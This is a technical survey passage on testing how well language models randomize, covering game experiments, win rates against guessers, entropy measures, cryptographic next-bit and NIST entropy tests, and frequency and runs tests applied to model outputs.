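Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 exploited the fixed rules. They won more often than people who faced the same programs in an earlier experiment by Brockbank and Vul, and they reached a near-optimal win rate sooner. The comparison is slightly uneven because the people knew that each program's strategy was fixed, while the models' prompt didn't mention it. The fourth model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT OSS 120B, won less often as its games went on. Neither the people nor the models did much better than chance against the most complicated fixed rule.

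The other eight programs used the player's earlier moves to predict the next one, then played the move that would beat it. Against the two hardest of these, people and GPT OSS 120B won less often than the equilibrium mix would have. The three stronger models did slightly better than the equilibrium mix, but this doesn't show that they were mixing. These programs were also predictable, so a model could get the same result by predicting its opponent's move in some rounds and having its own move predicted in others.

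Wang and colleagues also searched for short computer programs that could predict each player's next move. The program they chose for Gemini 2.5 Flash typically gave the model's actual move a probability of about 0.49, compared with 0.33 for a random guess. The programs for both Gemini models predicted the opponent's next move from the opponent's last move, and the one for GPT-5.1 used the last two. None of the programs accounted for an opponent who was also modeling the player. The team tre, at this stage, the programs as hypotheses about how the models choose. If the hypotheses are right, these models can play well without aiming for the equilibrium mix, because they ignore the usual reason for mixing, which is that the opponent may be trying to predict the player's moves.

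The prompt also encouraged this by showing the models every earlier round and instructing them to consider the opponent's strategy and decide on the best move. Against a weak opponent, following these instructions required departing from the equilibrium mix.

### Even splits without mixing

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model mixed when it didn't. In ordinary matching pennies the target is 50/50, and many habits produce that split. Foster counterbalanced the prompts by listing each action first in half of them. As Row at $k=2$, Gemma 4 always picked the first-listed action, so its choices came to exactly half Top and half Bottom. This matched the equilibrium mix even though the model made no random choices.

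Labels can have the same effect. When Nemotron 3.5 Lightning answered without reasoning, it chose the first-listed letter 49.9 percent of the time, so order seemed to make no difference. But it chose an action 48 percentage points more often when the action was labeled Z than when it was labeled W. Foster checked for this by comparing the 12 versions of each prompt, which varied the letters and their order. A model that really mixes should choose each action at about the same rate in all 12.

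The asymmetric game makes it easier to tell these habits apart. For $k=8$, different ways of playing predict different shares:

| How the model chooses | Share of Top as Row | Share of Left as Column |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium mix | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Safest mix | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| First-listed option, with counterbalanced prompts | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Best reply to an opponent who plays 50/50 | 1 | any share |
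| Highest joint earnings | 1 | 1 |

A tester who uses the asymmetric game needs results from both roles. Column's share can be used to distinguish the equilibrium mix from a habit of picking the first option, but Row's can't. Row's results are needed to detect a model that plays as if its opponent's mix were 50/50. As Column, that model would expect the same payoff from either option, so it could match the 1/8 share by accident, but as Row it would always play Top.

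### Changing the prompt

Many of these objections are about what the model was told, which testers can change. The most direct fix is to instruct the model to be random, as Lovering and colleagues did. If it still produces a predictable sequence, the tester can no longer attribute this to the model having no reason to mix.

The drawback of telling the model to randomize is that it no longer has to work that out from the game. A prompt that says to choose heads or tails with equal probability also states the odds, so the guesser only scores the answers. This is still a good test of calibration to the context, probably a better one than a prompt that leaves the odds implicit. If the prompt for the asymmetric game only says to "be random", the model must still find the right odds, so a wrong answer could come from bad game theory or bad sampling.

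The prompt could also tell the model that its opponent learns. This gives the model the reason to randomize that Bob lacked, without revealing the odds. A one-shot prompt could state that the opponent has already seen many choices by copies of the same model in the same situation, so a fixed choice would be easy to exploit.

The tester should also hide the opponent's moves, because a model that sees them may try to outguess the opponent, as Wang and colleagues' prompt encouraged. The n-gram guesser plays the same way whether or not its guesses are shown. A misleader that knows only that a capable opponent is studying its choices has little to exploit and good reason to mix evenly.

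## What a win rate measures

Even if the set-up gives a model good reason to mix evenly, its win rate depends on the guesser as well as on its own play. Let $m_i$ be the misleader's choice in round $i$ and $g_i$ the guess. Over $N$ rounds, the win rate is

$$W = \frac{\text{number of rounds with } g_i \neq m_i}{N} = 1 - A,$$

where $A$ is the guesser's accuracy. GPT-4-turbo's win rate of 0.33 was against one short program, and a better one might have predicted more of its choices.

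### The best possible guesser

Imagine a guesser who knows the exact probability $q_i$ that the misleader will choose heads in round $i$, given everything that has happened so far, but not how the draw will come out. This guesser can do no better than to name the likelier side, and will be wrong with probability $\min(q_i, 1-q_i)$. The misleader's expected win rate is the average of this quantity over the game:

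$$W^* = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min(q_i,\,1-q_i).$$

$W^*$ is at most 1/2, and it equals 1/2 only if every $q_i$ is 1/2, meaning the flips are fair and independent. A higher win rate against an ideal guesser therefore means less predictable play.

If the misleader flips a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, the ideal guesser always names the likelier side, so $W^*=\min(p,1-p)$. If the misleader instead switches sides with probability $s$ in every round, the ideal guesser predicts a switch whenever $s$ is above 1/2, and the misleader wins with probability $\min(s,1-s)$ after the first round. Five of Foster's six models switched 80 to 99 percent of the time. A misleader that switched with those probabilities would win only 1 to 20 percent of rounds after the first against the ideal guesser.

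The win rate measures how predictable a player is overall, but not why. A coin that lands heads 67 percent of the time, a player who switches 67 percent of the time, and a player who repeats the last choice 67 percent of the time all have a win rate of 0.33.

The win rate also converts directly to points, because the guesser scores an average of $A-W=1-2W$ per round. With the ideal guesser, this average is the misleader's exploitability, $1-2W^*$. Any real guesser's average is a lower bound on exploitability, so GPT-4-turbo's was at least about 0.34 points per round.

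### From win rates to bits

Entropy expresses unpredictability in bits, and a fair coin flip has exactly one bit. There are several kinds of entropy. For a coin that lands heads with probability $q$, the Shannon entropy and the min-entropy are

$$h(q) = -q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q), \qquad H_{\min}(q) = -\log_2\max(q,\,1-q).$$

Shannon entropy limits how far someone can compress a long record of flips. Min-entropy depends only on the probability of the more likely outcome, so it measures how well an opponent does by always guessing that outcome. At a win rate of 0.33 against the best possible guesser, Shannon entropy is $h(0.33)\approx 0.91$ bits per flip and min-entropy is $-\log_2 0.67\approx 0.58$ bits per flip.

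A player with a Shannon entropy of 0.91 bits per flip seems almost random, even though the opponent wins two rounds for every one it loses, because Shannon entropy hardly falls when the odds are close to even. If the opponent's accuracy is $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$, Shannon entropy falls by about $2.9\varepsilon^2$ bits, while min-entropy falls by about $2.9\varepsilon$ bits. Min-entropy therefore better indicates how a player will fare against an opponent. At a min-entropy of 0.58 bits per flip, the opponent could guess ten flips in a row about once in 55 attempts, compared with once in 1,024 for a fair coin.

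The figure of 0.91 also holds only if every round is equally predictable. Suppose a player flips a fair coin in two thirds of rounds and makes a fully predictable choice in the other third. The guesser is again right two thirds of the time, but the Shannon entropy averages only 0.67 bits. In general, a win rate of $W^*$ against the ideal guesser is compatible with any Shannon entropy between $2W^*$ and $h(W^*)$, or between 0.66 and 0.91 bits for a win rate of 0.33.

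If the guesser isn't ideal, only the upper limits remain. For the players in the prediction game, they are:

| Player | Win rate | Shannon entropy, at most | Min-entropy, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random number generator | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4-turbo and human volunteers | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4-turbo, not told to be random | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

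### Why a weak guesser makes a source look random

A weaker guesser raises the misleader's win rate. The n-gram guesser has a short memory and starts each game with no data. Suppose it faces a coin that lands tails two thirds of the time, and the current context has come up three times before. There is a 74 percent chance (20/27) that tails followed at least two of those times, so the guesser picks heads about a quarter of the time. It guesses correctly in 58 percent of such rounds, and the misleader wins 42 percent instead of the 33 percent it would win if the guesser always picked tails. Each context comes up only about six times in a game, so the guesser plays many rounds with this little information.

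A longer memory leaves the guesser with even less data on each context. There are 32 possible contexts of five choices, so each comes up about three times in 100 rounds. Most context lengths from one to five did about equally well, but that does not mean the models' patterns were short. A guesser with a longer memory may have gained from seeing more of a pattern and lost as much from having less data.

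### Win rates above one half

Lovering and colleagues treat a higher win rate as a sign of more random, and so better calibrated, outputs. This holds against the ideal guesser but can fail against any particular program. It fails, for example, when the misleader uses the n-gram guesser's code to choose the opposite of every guess.

Working through the game by hand shows that the player can win without any randomness. Because the guesser resolves ties in favor of heads, from round 6 on the counter-predicting player chooses tails the first time a context comes up, heads the second time, tails the third, and so on. The game opens TTHTTTTTHTHT. After 100 rounds the player has won every round and chosen 45 heads and 55 tails, well within the normal range for a fair coin. But the sequence has zero entropy because it is identical in every game, and from round 57 it repeats every 32 choices. A second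 guesser who ran the same simulation would predict all 100 choices, so the same sequence can have a win rate of 1.00 or 0.00, depending on the guesser.

A win rate of one half doesn't prove randomness either. The same player could choose the opposite of the guess in odd rounds and match it in even rounds. This gives another fixed sequence, with a win rate of 0.50. Judged by win rate, this player would look more random than a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time, although that coin has 0.97 bits of Shannon entropy per flip.

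A fair coin wins half its rounds on average against any guesser, so a win rate clearly above or below 0.50 is evidence against randomness, and 0.60 is as suspicious as 0.40. None of the models or volunteers averaged above 0.50, so this doesn't overturn the finding that they were predictable. Testers should still look at how far the win rate is from 0.50 in either direction, preferably with several different guessers.

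### How many rounds are enough

For a fair coin, the standard error of the win rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{W(1-W)}{N}},$$

which is 0.05 for one game of 100 rounds and 0.005 for 100 games. About 95 percent of single games with a fair coin therefore give a win rate between 0.40 and 0.60, and about 95 percent of 100-game averages fall between 0.49 and 0.51.

One game is usually enough to tell a win rate of 0.33 from chance. GPT-3.5's average of 0.40 would be a borderline result in a single game, since a fair coin would score that low about 3 percent of the time. Smaller departures from chance need much more data. A tester needs about $2/\varepsilon^2$ rounds to have an 80 percent chance of detecting, at the 5 percent significance level, that the guesser's accuracy is $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$. Detecting an edge of five percentage points over chance takes 800 rounds, and detecting an edge of one point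 takes 20,000.

The formula can greatly understate the standard error for a model, because rounds in the same conversation depend on each other. Suppose a model gets stuck on heads in a third of its games and plays like a fair coin in the rest. Its average win rate would be about 0.34, close to GPT-4-turbo's, but the standard error over 100 games would be 0.023 instead of 0.005. GPT-4-turbo can't have played exactly like this, because about 65 percent of its sequences would then have passed the runs test and only 25 percent did. But a milder version is possible, and readers can't check for it because Lovering and colleagues report only averages. The gap between GPT-4-turbo's 0.33 and GPT-4o's 0.36 is convincing if the standard errors are near 0.005, but could easily be due to chance if they are near 0.02. A tester can avoid this uncertainty by calculating each game's win rate and dividing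 the standard deviation of these rates by the square root of the number of games.

### The next-bit test

Cryptographers have a definition of randomness that is also based on guessing. They need generators that stretch a short random seed into a long sequence that nobody can tell from coin flips. The lecture notes *Pseudo-Random Number Generators*, from Stanford, define a next-bit test for such a generator. Let $x_1,\dots,x_m$ be its output. The generator passes if, for every position $i$ and every prediction program $M$ that runs within a time limit $t$,

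$$\left|\Pr[M(x_1,\dots,x_i)=x_{i+1}]-\tfrac12\right|<\varepsilon.$$

Because of the absolute value, a program that is reliably wrong counts against the generator as much as one that is reliably right. A counter-predicting player with a win rate of 1.00 would therefore fail.

In 1982 Andrew Yao stated that a generator passes this test against all efficient predictors exactly when it passes all efficient statistical tests. Reyzin, in *Notes for BU CAS CS 538*, explains the easier half of the proof. Running a predictor on a sequence and checking whether its guess is correct is itself a statistical test. If the guess is correct with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ on the generator's output, the test separates that output from true coin flips, where the probability is exactly one half. According to Reyzin, Yao seems to have found a proof only after his paper came out, and never published it.

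The other half starts with a test that distinguishes the generator's output from coin flips. Suppose we replace the output bits with true coin flips one position at a time. If the test's pass rate differs by $\delta$ between the original output and the string made entirely of coin flips, and there are $m$ positions, then replacing some single bit must change the pass rate by at least $\delta/m$. A predictor can use the test to guess that bit with an edge of at least $\delta/m$.

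A failed statistical test always implies some predictability, which connects the two measures in the prediction game. GPT-4o's sequences passed the runs test 19 percent of the time, while the random number generator's passed 98 percent of the time, a difference of 0.79. Over 100 flips, this difference guarantees that some predictor has an edge of at least 0.0079 in at least one round. The guarantee is very weak, since the n-gram guesser's average edge was 0.14.

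The definition requires that no efficient predictor does better than chance, but a game tests only one predictor. For example, a program that has seen enough output from Python's standard random number generator can work out the generator's internal state and compute everything that follows, so the generator fails the next-bit test. A guesser that uses simple frequency counts can't find this structure and will be right only about half the time.

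### Prediction tests for cryptographic hardware

Engineers who build sources of randomness for cryptographic keys also need to estimate entropy from outputs. Sönmez Turan, Barker and colleagues (2018), in *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation*, set out a standard procedure for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is usually called SP 800-90B. Laboratories collect at least a million outputs from a source, compared with 10,000 choices for each model in the prediction game. If the outputs may depend on each other, they apply ten estimation methods and keep the lowest estimate of min-entropy. Four of the methods are guessers:

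| Method | How it guesses the next output |
|---|---|
| MultiMCW | most common value among the last 63, 255, 1,023 or 4,095 outputs |
| Lag | repeats the output from 1 to 128 places back |
| MultiMMC | what most often followed the last 1 to 16 outputs |
| LZ78Y | looks up recent strings in a growing dictionary of earlier ones |

MultiMMC is very similar to the n-gram guesser. It runs 16 versions in parallel, one for each context length, and the version with the most correct predictions so far makes the next guess. MultiMMC therefore doesn't need a context length chosen in advance, and it can use short contexts until there is enough data for longer ones.

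The procedure then turns accuracy into an entropy estimate, with allowances for bad luck. If a method makes $C$ correct guesses out of $N$, its accuracy is $P=C/N$, and the upper end of a 99 percent confidence interval is

$$P' = P + 2.576\sqrt{\frac{P(1-P)}{N-1}}.$$

A second figure, $P_{\text{local}}$, is the accuracy at which the longest observed run of correct guesses would be at the 99th percentile. For a source of bits, the estimate is $-\log_2\max(P',P_{\text{local}},\tfrac12)$.

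The first allowance lowers the estimate substantially in short games. If a guesser is right exactly half the time over 100 rounds, the formula for $P'$ gives at most 0.67 bits per flip. This limit rises to 0.96 after 10,000 rounds and exceeds 0.99 after a million. GPT-4-turbo's win rate of 0.33 over 10,000 rounds gives 0.55 bits per flip with the allowance and 0.58 without it.

The second allowance covers long predictable stretches, which a win rate can hide. Sönmez Turan and colleagues compare a prediction method that is always right in the first half of the data and always wrong in the second with one that has an even chance of being right each time. Both have an accuracy of 50 percent, but the first method predicted its source perfectly for half the data. A model that plays well for 60 rounds and then chooses only tails would fail in a similar way.

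NIST also requires laboratories to restart the source 1,000 times and record 1,000 outputs after each restart. They analyze this table of a million outputs by row and by column, because a source could produce similar sequences after every restart even if each one looks random. This is a serious concern for language models because each new conversation is a restart. A model might open every game with heads. The n-gram guesser can't exploit that pattern because it keeps no data between games, but the pattern would be visible in the first column of a restart table.

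In addition to these tests of a source's outputs, the standard requires whoever submits the source to estimate its entropy by analyzing how it works. The final figure can't exceed that estimate. The tests aren't enough by themselves because a good pseudorandom generator with a known seed would do almost perfectly on all ten methods, even though anyone with the seed can compute every output. Outsiders who test a commercial model have no comparable analysis of its design.

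### How much simple predictors miss

Human sequences illustrate how far apart a simple predictor and a thorough one can be. In *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?*, Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2016) asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to imitate a fair coin. Each worker wrote 50 strings of eight flips, with 30 seconds for each string. The researchers told them that a program would check their strings and that they wouldn't be paid if it identified them as human with high confidence. After removing 53 people who relied too heavily on a few common strings, the researchers had 14,050 strings from 281 people.

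The task was to predict the eighth flip from the first seven. A predictor gave a probability of heads, and its error was the average squared difference between that probability and the outcome, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0. Always saying 50 percent gives an error of 0.25. The researchers tested two models from behavioral economics, both based on the idea that people expect heads and tails to even out quickly. In the more successful one, by Rabin and Vayanos, the probability of heads is

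$$\tfrac12-\alpha\sum_{k\ge 0}\delta^k y_{t-1-k},$$

where $y$ is $+1$ for an earlier heads and $-1$ for an earlier tails. Each earlier heads makes another less likely, by an amount that depends on $\alpha$ and shrinks with distance at a rate set by $\delta$.

This model had an error of 0.2491. Predicting new strings from how often heads followed each of the 128 possible strings of seven flips lowered the error to 0.2425. The behavioral model therefore captured only 0.0009 of an achievable 0.0075 improvement over the baseline error of 0.25, or 12 percent. In variations on the task, such as separating human strings from computer-generated ones or predicting later flips in longer strings, the better behavioral model captured between about 7 and 31 percent.

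The workers switched sides on 52 percent of flips, only slightly more often than a fair coin would. But after the sequence tails, heads, tails, they chose heads 60 percent of the time, while after three heads they chose tails only 52 percent of the time. They seem to have been more inclined to continue an alternating pattern than to end a streak, which the overall switching rate hides.

The errors can be converted into approximate win rates. A predictor that outputs the true probability $q$ has an expected squared error of $q(1-q)=\tfrac14-(q-\tfrac12)^2$. An error of 0.2425 therefore corresponds to probabilities that typically differ from one half by about 0.087, so a guesser using the table would be right at most about 59 percent of the time, and one using the behavioral model at most about 53 percent. Since the workers win when the guesser is wrong, their win rates would be at least about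 41 percent against the table and 47 percent against the behavioral model.

The volunteers in the prediction game won only 33% of their rounds, even though the n-gram guesser used shorter contexts and far less data than the table. One likely reason is that the guesser learned one person's habits, while the table combined 281 people whose habits partly cancel out. Removing the workers with the most repetitive strings also made the rest look less predictable. A game of 100 flips also gives people more time to fall into a routine than a string of eight. So the table shows the limit only for a guesser who sees the previous seven flips and has no information about who chose them.

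The table also worked on other people in slightly different tasks. Kleinberg and colleagues had new workers imitate coins labeled "r" and "2" or "@" and "!", and the original table predicted their flips with errors of 0.2451 and 0.2456. A guesser for language models could likewise start each game with counts from the model's earlier games. Lovering and colleagues collected 100 games for each model, so the last game would start with almost 10,000 recorded choices instead of none.

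### An opponent that reads the probabilities

An opponent playing against an open-weight model doesn't need to learn from the model's past choices, because it can use the model's probabilities directly. Peter West and Christopher Potts gave their opponent this access in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and compared the base model with four instruction-tuned versions. Tulu-SFT was trained on example answers, and Tulu-DPO was also trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Tulu-Full added reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for good answers. The fourth version, Llama-Instruct, was Meta's own.

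Each model played 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors. Before each round, the opponent added up the model's probabilities, for each move, of the tokens that could begin "rock", "paper" or "scissors", then played the move that beats the likeliest one. The model's move was sampled at temperature 1.

The second game was hide and seek. The model picked a hiding place, and the opponent searched the place with the highest probability. The net score is the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost. A model that chose uniformly would score 71.4, which corresponds to seven hiding places, since it would escape six times out of seven. Uniform play in rock-paper-scissors has a net score of zero.

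| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu-SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu-DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu-Full | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base model did best in all four columns but was still far from uniform. If the rounds were independent, the standard error of a net score in rock-paper-scissors would be a little over one point. The 35-point gap between the 70B base model and Llama-Instruct is therefore far too large to be chance, while the 3.8-point gap between the 8B base model and Tulu-SFT is less certain. All the models come from one family, and the prompt didn't tell them to be random or mention that the opponent could see their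 probabilities.

The model loses exactly when the opponent has predicted its move, so loss rates are easier to compare with the earlier results. The 70B Llama-Instruct lost 67.1 percent of its rounds, while uniform play would lose 33.3 percent. Its loss rate corresponds to a min-entropy of 0.58 bits per move, out of a possible 1.58. The 70B base model lost 49.4 percent, which corresponds to 1.02 bits per move.

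The net scores in rock-paper-scissors understate exploitability because the opponent maximized its chance of winning each round, which doesn't always give the best net score. If a model plays rock and scissors half the time each, an opponent that plays paper to beat rock wins and loses equally often. Playing rock would be better because it beats scissors and never loses. This affected the 70B base model, which won 34.4 percent of its rounds and tied only 16.2 percent. Against the same moves, an opponent that played the model's likeliest move would have turned the model's wins into losses and its ties into wins, lowering the model's net score from −15.0 to −18.2. That 3.2-point difference is small compared with Llama-Instruct's net score of −50.1.

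The opponent comes close to the ideal guesser. The prompt contains the whole history, so past moves add no information once the probabilities of the next move are known. West and Potts note that their probabilities are approximate, because they come from the first token while the actual move comes from the full reply. The opponent also looks only one round ahead.

An opponent that reads the model's probabilities can detect patterns that an n-gram guesser can't. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.9 if its choices five and six rounds ago were the same, and 0.1 if they were different. This opponent is right 90 percent of the time from the start. Over a long game, heads and tails follow every sequence of four choices equally often, so an n-gram guesser that looks at the last four choices is right only about half the time. In a ten-round game of rock-paper-scissors, the guesser would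 miss even simpler patterns, because there are 81 possible sequences of four moves and it would have almost no chance to see one twice.

When a model reasons before it answers, the guesser that learns from history has the advantage, because the next-token probabilities at any one point don't show how random the choice was. This guesser uses only the final choices, which reflect any randomness or regularity the reasoning introduced.

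## Frequency, repetition and runs: other measures taken from outputs

The win rate doesn't show whether a misleader favors one side or switches too often. A tester can distinguish the two habits with other statistics computed from the same record of choices. Some test whether each option came up at the right rate, and others test whether the choices were independent.

### Comparing frequencies

Total variation distance expresses the size of a frequency error. If a model chose option $i$ in a share $\hat p_i$ of its answers, and the prompt calls for a share $p_i$, the distance is

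$$\text{TV} = \tfrac12\sum_i |\hat p_i - p_i|.$$

A model that simulates a fair coin but outputs "heads" 70 percent of the time has a distance of 0.2, because a fifth of its answers would have to change to correct the frequencies. Chance alone also produces some distance. In 100 flips of a fair coin, the number of heads differs from 50 by about four on average, which gives a distance of 0.04.

The chi-square test checks whether chance is a plausible explanation. It compares the number of times each option came up, $O_i$, with the expected number, $E_i$:

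$$\chi^2=\sum_i \frac{(O_i-E_i)^2}{E_i}.$$

For 60 heads in 100 flips, $\chi^2$ is 4.0, just above the 3.84 that a fair coin exceeds 5 percent of the time. For 600 heads in 1,000 flips, it is 40, although the total variation distance is 0.1 in both cases. Two models' $\chi^2$ values are therefore comparable only if the models gave the same number of answers.

Neither formula takes account of the order of numbers on a scale. If a model answers too many eights and too few sevens, the error counts the same as too many zeros and too few sevens. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses cumulative shares instead. Let $\hat F(x)$ be the share of the model's answers that are at most $x$, and let $F(x)$ be the share that should be. The statistic is the largest gap between them:

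$$D=\max_x|\hat F(x)-F(x)|.$$

This also works for continuous quantities such as waiting times, where values rarely repeat. A tester without a formula for $F$ can use a large sample from the correct source instead.

These three numbers measure only how often each answer appears, so reordering the answers doesn't change them. A player who strictly alternates between heads and tails gets a perfect score of zero on all three.

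### Counting runs

A run is an unbroken stretch of the same choice. HHTHTT has four runs: HH, T, H and TT. The Wald–Wolfowitz runs test from the prediction game compares the number of runs with the number that independent choices would produce, given the player's totals of heads and tails. For $n_H$ heads and $n_T$ tails in $N$ flips, the mean and variance of the number of runs are

$$\mu=\frac{2n_Hn_T}{N}+1,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{(\mu-1)(\mu-2)}{N-1}.$$

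With 50 heads and 50 tails, $\mu$ is 51 and $\sigma$ is about 5. At the 5 percent level, the test rejects independence if the number of runs is more than 1.96 standard deviations from the mean, so it rejects sequences with 41 runs or fewer, or 61 or more. A player who switches sides 60 percent of the time makes about 59 switches in 99 opportunities, which produces about 60 runs. This is just below the upper cutoff of 61, so around half of this player's sequences would pass.

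The test takes the totals of heads and tails as given, so a biased coin passes as often as a fair one. If a coin lands tails 67 percent of the time, the formula gives an expected count of about 45 runs, and independent flips produce about that many. An opponent who always guesses tails would still win two thirds of the rounds. The alternating player produces equal numbers of heads and tails but 100 runs, almost ten standard deviations more than expected.

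| Player | Share of heads | Typical number of runs in 100 flips | Sequences that pass | Long-run win rate against an ideal guesser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 50% | 51 | 95% | 0.50 |
| Coin that lands tails 67% of the time | 33% | 45 | 95% | 0.33 |
| Switches 60% of the time | 50% | 60 | about 50% | 0.40 |
| Switches 67% of the time | 50% | 67 | about 7% | 0.33 |
| Strictly alternates | 50% | 100 | 0% | 0 |
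| Repeats HHTT | 50% | 50 | 100% | 0 |

The last row shows why a pass never proves randomness. A player who repeats HHTT 25 times has exactly 50 heads and 50 runs, and so passes both the chi-square test and the runs test. But the n-gram guesser with a context of four makes its last mistake in round 8, and the player wins only 5 of the 100 rounds. A pass can also mean that the sequence was too short to reveal a weaker habit. A player who switches 55 percent of the time would pass in about 85 percent of 100-round games.

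GPT-4-turbo and the human volunteers both had a win rate of 0.33, although 25 percent of GPT-4-turbo's sequences passed the runs test and only 7 percent of the volunteers' did. The table also suggests how this could happen, because the volunteers' results look like those of people who switch too often. A player who switches 67 percent of the time would match their pass rate and, against an ideal guesser, their win rate. The n-gram guesser is weaker than an ideal one, so the volunteers probably had other habits it could exploit, or some of them switched much more than others.

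GPT-4-turbo might have switched a little less but also favored one side. This is a guess, because Lovering and colleagues don't report how often each player chose heads or switched. GPT-4-turbo can't have behaved simply like a biased coin, since three quarters of its sequences failed. The difference in switching could have been small, because a player who switches 63 percent of the time passes about a quarter of the time.

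The runs test is undefined for a sequence of 100 heads because the variance in its formula is zero. When the prompt didn't tell GPT-4-turbo to be random, none of its sequences passed the test. Strict alternation between heads and tails would produce this result, but so could sequences of all heads or all tails if the code counted an undefined result as a failure.

### Too many sevens and too few repeats

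With more than two options, a tester can check independence by counting repeats. West and Potts did this in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, using the same Llama 3.1 models as in their rock-paper-scissors games. They first asked each model for one random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers, so each number should have come up about 136 times.

The instruction-tuned models strongly favored 7, which people also pick too often when they try to be random. Llama-Instruct answered 7 most of the time. The base models also gave 7 more often than any other number, but their answers were much closer to uniform. Every model gave the same number of answers, so their chi-square values can be compared, and the tuned models' values were roughly ten times those of the base models or more. Each 70-billion-parameter model's answers were less uniform than those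 of the 8-billion-parameter version.

West and Potts raised the temperature of the smaller tuned models until the entropy of the next token was at least as high as the base model's. The tuned models' numbers were still less uniform than the base model's, apparently because much of the added randomness went to text that wasn't a valid answer.

West and Potts then asked for ten random integers in one reply. The frequencies became much flatter, and three of the four large tuned models now had lower chi-square values than their base model:

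| Model | Chi-square, 8B | Chi-square, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 13.9 | 29.2 |
| Tulu-SFT | 52.3 | 21.8 |
| Tulu-DPO | 100.8 | 22.9 |
| Tulu-Full | 129.1 | 18.3 |
| Llama-Instruct | 115.1 | 43.6 |

But the tuned models avoided using a number twice. Ten independent draws from eleven numbers are all different with probability

$$\frac{11!}{11^{10}}\approx 0.0015,$$

or about once in 650 sequences. For every tuned model, a sequence without repeats was the most common kind. The base models and Python's random number generator most often produced three repeats.

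Avoiding repeats lowers chi-square. If a model always gave ten different numbers out of a possible eleven, leaving one out at random, its chi-square would average 1, while independent draws would average 10. The low values for the large tuned models therefore don't show that they were more random than the base model. A value far below 10 would itself be a reason to suspect that the draws weren't independent.

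These sequences are easy to exploit. If a model never repeats a number, only two candidates remain for the tenth, and a guesser will be right at least half the time instead of once in eleven. Llama-Instruct, Tulu-DPO and Tulu-Full also tended to put particular numbers in particular positions. The base models and Tulu-SFT did this much less.

### Coin flips from earlier models

Similar habits appear in coin flips. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) tested six models that developers have since replaced: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. At a temperature of 1, the prompt "flip a fair coin" produced heads 81 to 100 percent of the time. In earlier research, about 80 percent of the sequences people imagined began with heads.

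When Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked models for 20 coin flips, most balanced heads and tails too evenly and switched between them too often. A fair coin switches 3.5 times on average in eight flips. Most models averaged about five switches, or 71 percent of opportunities, even at higher temperatures, compared with about 60 percent for people. At a 71 percent switching rate, only about 1 percent of 100-flip sequences would pass the runs test. GPT-4 often alternated strictly at a temperature of zero.

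GPT-3.5 was an exception. It produced more long runs, and its flips were harder to predict. This is consistent with the prediction game, in which a later version had the highest pass rate among the models. But at a temperature of 1, 78 percent of GPT-3.5's replies contained too few readable flips to use, so this result comes from a small and possibly unusual share of its answers.

The format in which a model writes its flips can change whether it switches between heads and tails too often or too rarely. Llama 3 switched 65 percent of the time when it separated the letters with spaces, but 38 percent when it wrote them as one unbroken string. A long enough sequence would fail the runs test for having too many runs in the first format and too few in the second. Llama 3 also began 97 percent of its sequences with HTHH. Comparing the openings would reveal this, but a runs test on each sequence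 separately wouldn't.

The models probably didn't learn to alternate by copying coin flips from their training data. Van Koevering and Kleinberg searched 500,000 documents each from Wikipedia and C4, a large collection of web text, and found no sequence of ten or more flips. The models also switched too often when the prompt described random bits or a random walk, or asked them to assign patients to treatment and control groups. In Foster's experiment with letters, some models from 2026 still switched too often.

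### Reactions to the last round

In a game, a choice can depend on the opponent's moves as well as the player's own. Suppose a misleader in matching pennies repeats the last choice after a win and switches after a loss. The misleader then always plays the opposite of the guesser's last guess. If the guesser flips a fair coin, the misleader's choices are also fair coin flips, so no test of those choices alone can detect this rule, but anyone who sees the guesses can predict every choice after the first.

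A tester can detect this by recording both players' moves and comparing how often the player repeats a move after a win, a tie and a loss. Vidler and Walsh (2025), in *Playing games with Large language models*, had two copies of GPT-4o-mini play rock-paper-scissors against each other. They reported how often each move and each tie occurred, but not what the model did after each result, so their data don't show whether a loss made it more likely to switch moves.

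In single-round games with the basic prompt, the model chose rock 79 percent of the time, so its choices had a total variation distance of about 0.46 from equal shares. Adding the word "randomly" to another version of the prompt raised the share of rock from 75 to 90 percent. The share was still 87 percent when that prompt also explained that randomizing was the best strategy.

The moves were more balanced when the copies played 100 rounds and could see all earlier ones. With the basic prompt, the shares were 39 percent rock, 38 percent paper and 24 percent scissors. However, 47 percent of rounds were ties, whereas two players choosing independently with these shares would tie in about 35 percent.

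Vidler and Walsh suggest that the model may have been averse to losing and preferred a tie. But neither copy could aim for a tie without predicting the other's move. A simpler explanation is that both copies received the same history, so their probabilities rose and fell together. That would be serial dependence, though not necessarily a reaction to the last result.

In one game of 1,000 rounds, ties rose from 72 percent in the first 100 rounds to 81 percent in the rest. This increase need not reflect an aversion to losing either. The model chose rock 89 percent of the time in the later rounds, and two players who independently chose rock that often would tie about 80 percent of the time.

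### UnpredictaBench

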